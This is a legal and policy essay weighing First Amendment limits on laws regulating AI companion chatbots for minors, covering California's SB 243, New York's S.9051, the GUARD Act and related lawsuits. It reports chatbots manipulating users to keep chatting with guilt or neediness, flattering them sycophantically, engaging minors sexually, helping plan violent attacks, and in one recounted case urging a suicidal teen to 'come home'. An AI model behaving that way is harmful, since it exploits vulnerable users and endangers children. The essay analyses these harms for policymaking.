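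Barthold's better argument rests on the user's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a federal law let the Postal Service withhold communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it burdened the addressee's rights, whether or not a publisher in Beijing had any rights of its own. In Barthold's view, a person who may read foreign propaganda may also read an answer from a language model, even if no one at the company expressed anything. The analogy is incomplete, because people wrote the propaganda and the Court has never considered text without a human author. But if that difference were decisive, a state could order every chatbot to give the official answer on immigration or abortion, and few judges would accept that.

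Thayer, writing for the America First Policy Institute, reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that a chatbot mainly responds to its user and so works more like a tool than a speaker. He relies on the footnote in *Moody* about algorithms that respond only to users' behavior. He also writes that a chatbot is no more a public square, where citizens debate each other, "than a child's diary".

The diary example weakens Thayer's argument, because a state can't dictate what a girl writes in her diary, and a chatbot's user also writes half of the conversation. The *Moody* footnote only left a question open. Thayer reads *TikTok v. Garland* as suggesting that a law with a neutral main purpose may escape First Amendment review, but the Court there applied intermediate scrutiny. He is more persuasive on remedies. He would require chatbot companies to create accounts, check ages and link each child's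 account to a parent's, much as property owners must fence a swimming pool that might attract children. He advises legislators to avoid content-based restrictions, so even his argument gives little support to a rule about what a chatbot may say.

The law professor Mary Anne Franks, quoted by Bloomberg Government, says that output can be speech and still be unprotected, such as when it is a threat or sexual exploitation. The Minnesota Supreme Court drew a similar line when it upheld the state's ban on assisting suicide through words. A state drafting a chatbot law could apply that line without first deciding whether everything chatbots write is speech.

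Eugene Volokh objects that emotional manipulation can't cost speech its First Amendment protection, because most great literature is manipulative. *Romeo and Juliet* makes teenage suicide look romantic, and he doesn't want a jury deciding whether that portrayal was reasonable. However, the play is the same for every reader, while a companion chatbot responds to what a particular child has just disclosed. *Brown*, the video game case, held that interactivity does not remove protection, but it did not prevent a state from proving that a particular kind of interaction is dangerous.

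The next ruling may come from a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The widow of a man who died in the shooting claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 the widow responded that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court could accept OpenAI's argument about duty and never decide the speech question. Until a higher court decides that question, drafters would be wise to assume that a limit on chatbot output burdens at least the user's right to receive speech.

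### Evidence on use and harm

Many teenagers use chatbots, but fewer use them as companions. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which Bernstein cites, found that 64% of U.S. teenagers use chatbots, and Thayer adds that about 30% do so daily. In a survey of 1,060 teenagers by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 33% had used AI companions for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support or romance. A ban on AI companions would mainly affect the smaller group, unless it defined companions broadly enough to include a friendly homework chatbot.

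The experiments involve adults. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for 28 days, and the heaviest users reported more signs of dependence. Bernstein cites this study for the claim that heavy use "increases loneliness". But the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions such as text or voice, not to amounts of use, so people who were already lonely may have chosen to chat more. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested flattering responses directly in a 2026 paper in *Science*. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair it and more willing to use the model again. This is better evidence of causation, but the harm is much milder than those in the lawsuits.

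Some evidence points to benefits. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These were about 30 people describing their own experience, and there was no comparison group, so the survey does not show that Replika prevents suicide. But a legislature that considers individual accounts of harm should also consider these accounts of benefit.

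In 2025 two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adult researchers pose as children on Character.AI. They recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, about 13 an hour, including sexual conversations with accounts registered to minors. Testers in 2026 asked ten popular chatbots to help plan a violent attack, and eight helped. Because both groups of testers were looking for failures, their results don't measure how often an ordinary teenager would encounter them, and the rate is probably lower. The results are still strong evidence that the safeguards didn't work, and a state can rely on them without needing a theory about loneliness.

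Bernstein's wider claim, that companions are accelerating an epidemic of loneliness, has less support. She notes that the time people aged 15 to 24 spend in person with friends fell from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 35 in 2024, but most of that decline happened before companion chatbots were common. She also cites an American Psychological Association health advisory warning that companions may displace real friendships. That concern is reasonable, but research has not yet shown that it is happening.

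The most serious claims come from lawsuits. Families had filed six suits against Character.AI and OpenAI by October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws. Florida had sued earlier, and in September its attorney general asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing models, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. These are accusations, and a settlement like the one in *Garcia* doesn't establish that they are true. Bernstein calls the harms "documented", but several of the sources for that claim are complaints, and one is a press release from a law center that represents families.

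Barthold also notes that because so many people use chatbots, some will die by suicide soon after using one even if the chatbot had no effect. If chatbots had no effect, about 64 of every 100 teenagers who died by suicide would still be chatbot users. A legislature therefore learns little from the fact that a child had the app, and much more from the transcripts, which show whether the chatbot encouraged the child, ignored the danger or tried to help.

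### Treating companions as a public health problem

In an article published by the Brookings Institution, Bernstein proposes regulating AI companions somewhat like drugs and medical devices. A company would have to show before launch that its product has working safeguards, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. A regulator could recall products already on the market. She argues that what critics call bans on companions for minors are really recalls, because a company can redesign its product and offer it again.

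Her best argument is that a company that makes its companion less clingy may lose users to competitors that don't, and a common standard would remove that disadvantage. Recalls would also be easier than they are for cars, because a company can change a chatbot remotely. Delay does harm, because users who have grown attached to a companion suffer when its personality changes.

The proposal is harder to defend under the First Amendment, because strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state. If chatbot output is speech, requiring a license before anyone may receive it is a prior restraint, which Barthold notes is usually unconstitutional. Calling the measure a recall wouldn't help much, because the Supreme Court held in *Chiles* that a state can't turn speech into conduct by relabeling it. Bernstein answers that flattery and human-like behavior are functions of the product. But a chatbot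 flatters through what it writes, so a regulator would have to read the output to find the defect.

Other critics doubt that bans are good policy. Ambrose (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many bills copy ineffective measures from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against specific documented harms. Even parental controls are controversial if the law prescribes them. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects to a federal bill for that reason.

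Bernstein replies that minors routinely get around parental controls and that companies have little reason to enforce them. The allegations in *Garcia* partly support her, because the boy's parents took away his phone and he found it. But a child who can find a hidden phone can probably get past an age check too. Parental controls have another weakness with companions. A parent who sees only how long a child has chatted doesn't know whether the chatbot is helping with algebra or urging the child to keep secrets. An alert about conversations on self-harm would be more useful to the parent, but it would discourage some teenagers from confiding in anyone.

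### A ban on AI companions for under-18s

The GUARD Act would prohibit companies from giving minors access to chatbots that simulate human relationships and require age verification to enforce the ban. Character.AI voluntarily closed its open-ended companion chats to teenagers in November 2025.

A court would probably apply strict scrutiny to a federal ban, because deciding whether a chatbot simulates friendship usually requires looking at what it says. A tutoring chatbot could acceptably tell a student "Your essay needs a clearer thesis," but saying "I missed you today" could make it a companion. The government could argue that companionship is a form of interaction rather than a subject, as the Eleventh Circuit reasoned about social media. That argument might be enough for intermediate scrutiny in Florida or Georgia. It is less convincing for companions, because a social media site remains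 one whatever people post there, whereas a chatbot becomes a companion largely through its words.

Preventing suicide and sexual exploitation would count as compelling interests, but it is less certain that protecting teenagers from emotional dependence would. Barthold doubts that the state has a compelling interest in limiting minors to speech that legislators consider emotionally safe, and *Erznoznik* gives him some support. The experiments so far don't show that minors suffer an injury beyond the attachment itself.

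The weakest step in the case for a complete ban is the fit, because teenagers also use companions for harmless role-play, religious discussion or practice for a difficult conversation. If 330,000 of every million teenagers use chatbots in a personal way and 1% of those, or 3,300, have a dangerous exchange, a ban would restrict 100 teenagers for each one it might protect. The government can reply that the danger may be death, which justifies more restriction than a risk of lost sleep would. But it would still need to show that no less restrictive means would work, and a challenger could cite the milder laws that California, Washington and New York have already enacted. The ban would also require adults to prove their age to use a lawful product.

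The bill would be stronger if it banned only sexual conversations with minors and the encouragement of self-harm. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a Senate proposal along these lines, which would also require parental safeguards. For sexual material that is obscene for minors, *Paxton* allows an age check under intermediate scrutiny. Barthold suggests asking for proof of age only when a prompt would produce material that minors have no right to see, so an adult who wants help with a recipe would not have to show identification. The narrower ban would not protect a 13-year-old who spends six hours a day with an affectionate chatbot that complies with it. If Congress wants to protect her, it could require parental consent for younger children, but it would then need evidence that they are at greater risk.

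### What the Minnesota "nudification" case did not decide

Minnesota has banned a different kind of AI product outright. Its law, House File 1606, prohibits technology that alters an image of a person to add a realistic "intimate part" that wasn't in the original, and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the law is a content-based restriction and covers too much protected speech.

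The company lost twice without a ruling on that argument. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the federal trial court denied a temporary restraining order on July 31 because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On September 4 the court denied a preliminary injunction without discussing whether xAI was likely to win. It cited the delay and the lack of irreparable harm, and found that the balance of harms and the public interest favored the state "steeply". The company appealed the same day.

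The rulings therefore leave open whether a generated image is protected speech, whether strict scrutiny applies, whether Minnesota has a compelling interest, and whether the ban is narrow enough. Another state can't cite them as approval of a product ban. Even if Minnesota wins on the merits, its law would be an imperfect model for a ban on companions. A fake nude image injures an identifiable person, who usually hasn't consented, while a companion's user has chosen the conversation and may value it.

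Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law 65 days before it takes effect. A company that waits until the last week of December to challenge it could lose for the same reason xAI did, even if its First Amendment argument is strong.

### Disclosure and a response to signs of suicide

California's SB 243 leaves companion chatbots available to minors. The company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. For users it knows to be minors, it must also repeat the disclosure at least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break. The chatbot may talk to users only if the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

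A court will probably treat these duties differently. Even Barthold concedes that "You are talking to a machine" is about as factual and uncontroversial as a statement can be. If the court considers it commercial speech, *Zauderer* applies and the state should win. Barthold argues that *Zauderer* should not apply, because a conversation, like a newspaper column, does not become commercial speech just because someone pays for it. He also considers frequent repetition a burden. A Florida bill that failed in 2026 would have required the notice every hour, so a minor who chatted for six hours could have seen it six times after the start, compared with about twice under California's rule.

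The more serious problem is that the disclosure may not accomplish much. Most teenagers already know that a chatbot isn't human. Character.AI displayed a notice above its chats that everything the characters said was made up, and users became attached to them anyway. Under strict scrutiny, a state would need evidence that reminders reduce dependence, while under *Zauderer* it would only need to show that the disclosure is reasonably related to its aim. Whether a court would uphold the duty therefore depends heavily on which test applies.

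The break reminder is the weakest part of the law. "You should take a break" is advice, and Barthold objects that requiring it makes a company deliver the government's opinion. As with social media warnings, a count of the user's minutes would be legally safer.

The suicide protocol would probably face strict scrutiny, because the content of the conversation triggers it, but it is also the provision most likely to survive. Preventing suicide is a compelling interest, and a referral reaches the person at risk during the conversation, which a public campaign can't do. Barthold, who opposes most chatbot laws, accepts that a referral requirement could pass. But he objects to the duty to prevent suicidal content, because a company might read it as a reason to end the conversation, leaving a distressed person with only a telephone number. He also objects to letting users sue over violations, because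 he expects companies to protect themselves by giving referrals at odd moments.

A redraft could address both objections by stating that the chatbot may continue a supportive conversation after the referral, and by protecting a company that follows a published clinical protocol from damages. The drawback is that families could no longer recover damages when a company followed the protocol but it failed. The protocol should also cover indirect signs of suicide risk. In his last exchange with the character, as Barthold recounts it, Sewell Setzer asked what it would say if he could "come home right now", and it urged him to. A filter that searched only for the word "suicide" would have missed this, although earlier messages might have revealed the danger.

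California went further in September 2026, when, Levy reports, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law under which chatbot developers must assess how their products could harm children, explain what they did to prevent that harm and undergo an outside audit. The law will be easier to defend than the risk reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2024 if its assessments concern measurable failures, such as how often a chatbot discusses sex with an account registered to a 12-year-old, rather than whether the chatbot's opinions are good for children.

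### A ban on designs that discourage leaving

Some companions plead with users who try to leave. Bernstein quotes one message that a Harvard Business School team recorded: "Please don’t leave, I need you!" Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on popular companion apps and found that the apps answered roughly four in ten with guilt, neediness or some other emotional tactic. In their experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This is unusually direct evidence that a design causes people to keep talking, but it doesn't show that the design causes illness, and the participants were all adults.

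The new law in New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) doesn't mention this tactic by name, but its closest clauses prohibit "emotional appeals" and output that puts engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails. Other clauses prohibit the chatbot from suggesting that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user, giving its "personal opinions", encouraging secrecy, or engaging in "flattery or sycophancy". A company must withhold these features from minors and from anyone whose age it hasn't checked, so an adult who declines an age check also gets the restricted chatbot. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

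Whether strict scrutiny applies depends on what the rule prohibits. A ban on hidden exit buttons or ten-second delays would face rational-basis review or, at most, intermediate scrutiny, because a company can comply without considering what the chatbot says. A ban on the words "please don't leave" is content-based. A challenger could also call New York's rule on flattery viewpoint discrimination, which the Supreme Court condemned in *Chiles*. Under that rule, a chatbot may tell a student that her poem is bad, but the company risks a penalty if the chatbot praises the poem too warmly. The state could answer that it prohibits only insincere praise, but it would then have to explain how a chatbot's praise can be sincere.

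The law's broad definition makes the fit worse, because it includes any generative AI system with a language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That covers general-purpose assistants as well as companions. Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version covered tutoring tools, coding assistants and applications for people with disabilities. The final version exempts research and technical tools only if they can't discuss anything else, so a coding assistant that can also answer questions about the weather would not be exempt.

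A narrower definition could exclude important products. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies have sought wording that would exempt some of their key products. Bernstein points out that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's chatbot all have companion features, so an exemption for general-purpose assistants would leave out some of the products that teenagers use most. A better law would cover every chatbot but prohibit much less.

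One New York clause could interfere with suicide prevention. It prohibits a chatbot from using information about a minor's health or personal life that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The clause would serve its purpose of making a companion less able to cultivate a relationship. But a girl who described a suicide plan on Monday night might return on Tuesday to a chatbot that could not take it into account. The legislature should add an exception that lets chatbots use earlier messages to protect the user's safety.

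The argument for a rule on leaving is weakest where it separates design from speech, and a drafter can avoid much of that difficulty by regulating the moment of departure. Once a minor says she wants to stop, the company would have to let her leave immediately and could send no further messages in that session, regardless of their content. The rule would still burden speech, so courts would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, but the burden would be small because the user has asked to end the conversation. The rule should make an exception for crisis referrals, since a goodbye can be a sign of danger. That exception depends on content, so the state would have to defend it as part of its suicide protocol.

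A state could also prohibit chatbots from falsely claiming that they will suffer if the user leaves. Barthold accepts that a legislature might be able to stop chatbots from actively deceiving people about being human, and a false claim of suffering that keeps a customer online is a similar deception. The Supreme Court held in *Alvarez* that falsehood alone does not remove First Amendment protection, so the law would do better to cover only false claims that serve to prolong use. Role-play makes such a law harder to write, because an exemption for fiction would excuse most of what Character.AI's characters say, while a rule without one would apply to a story in which the user wants a sailor's wife to beg her husband to stay.

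Finally, the state could prohibit companies from training or adjusting a chatbot to make minors' conversations longer. Companies could comply without judging any message, and the attorney general could check their training records without reading children's chats. The rule would not stop every plea to keep talking, because a model can also learn such pleas from the novels and film scripts in its training data.
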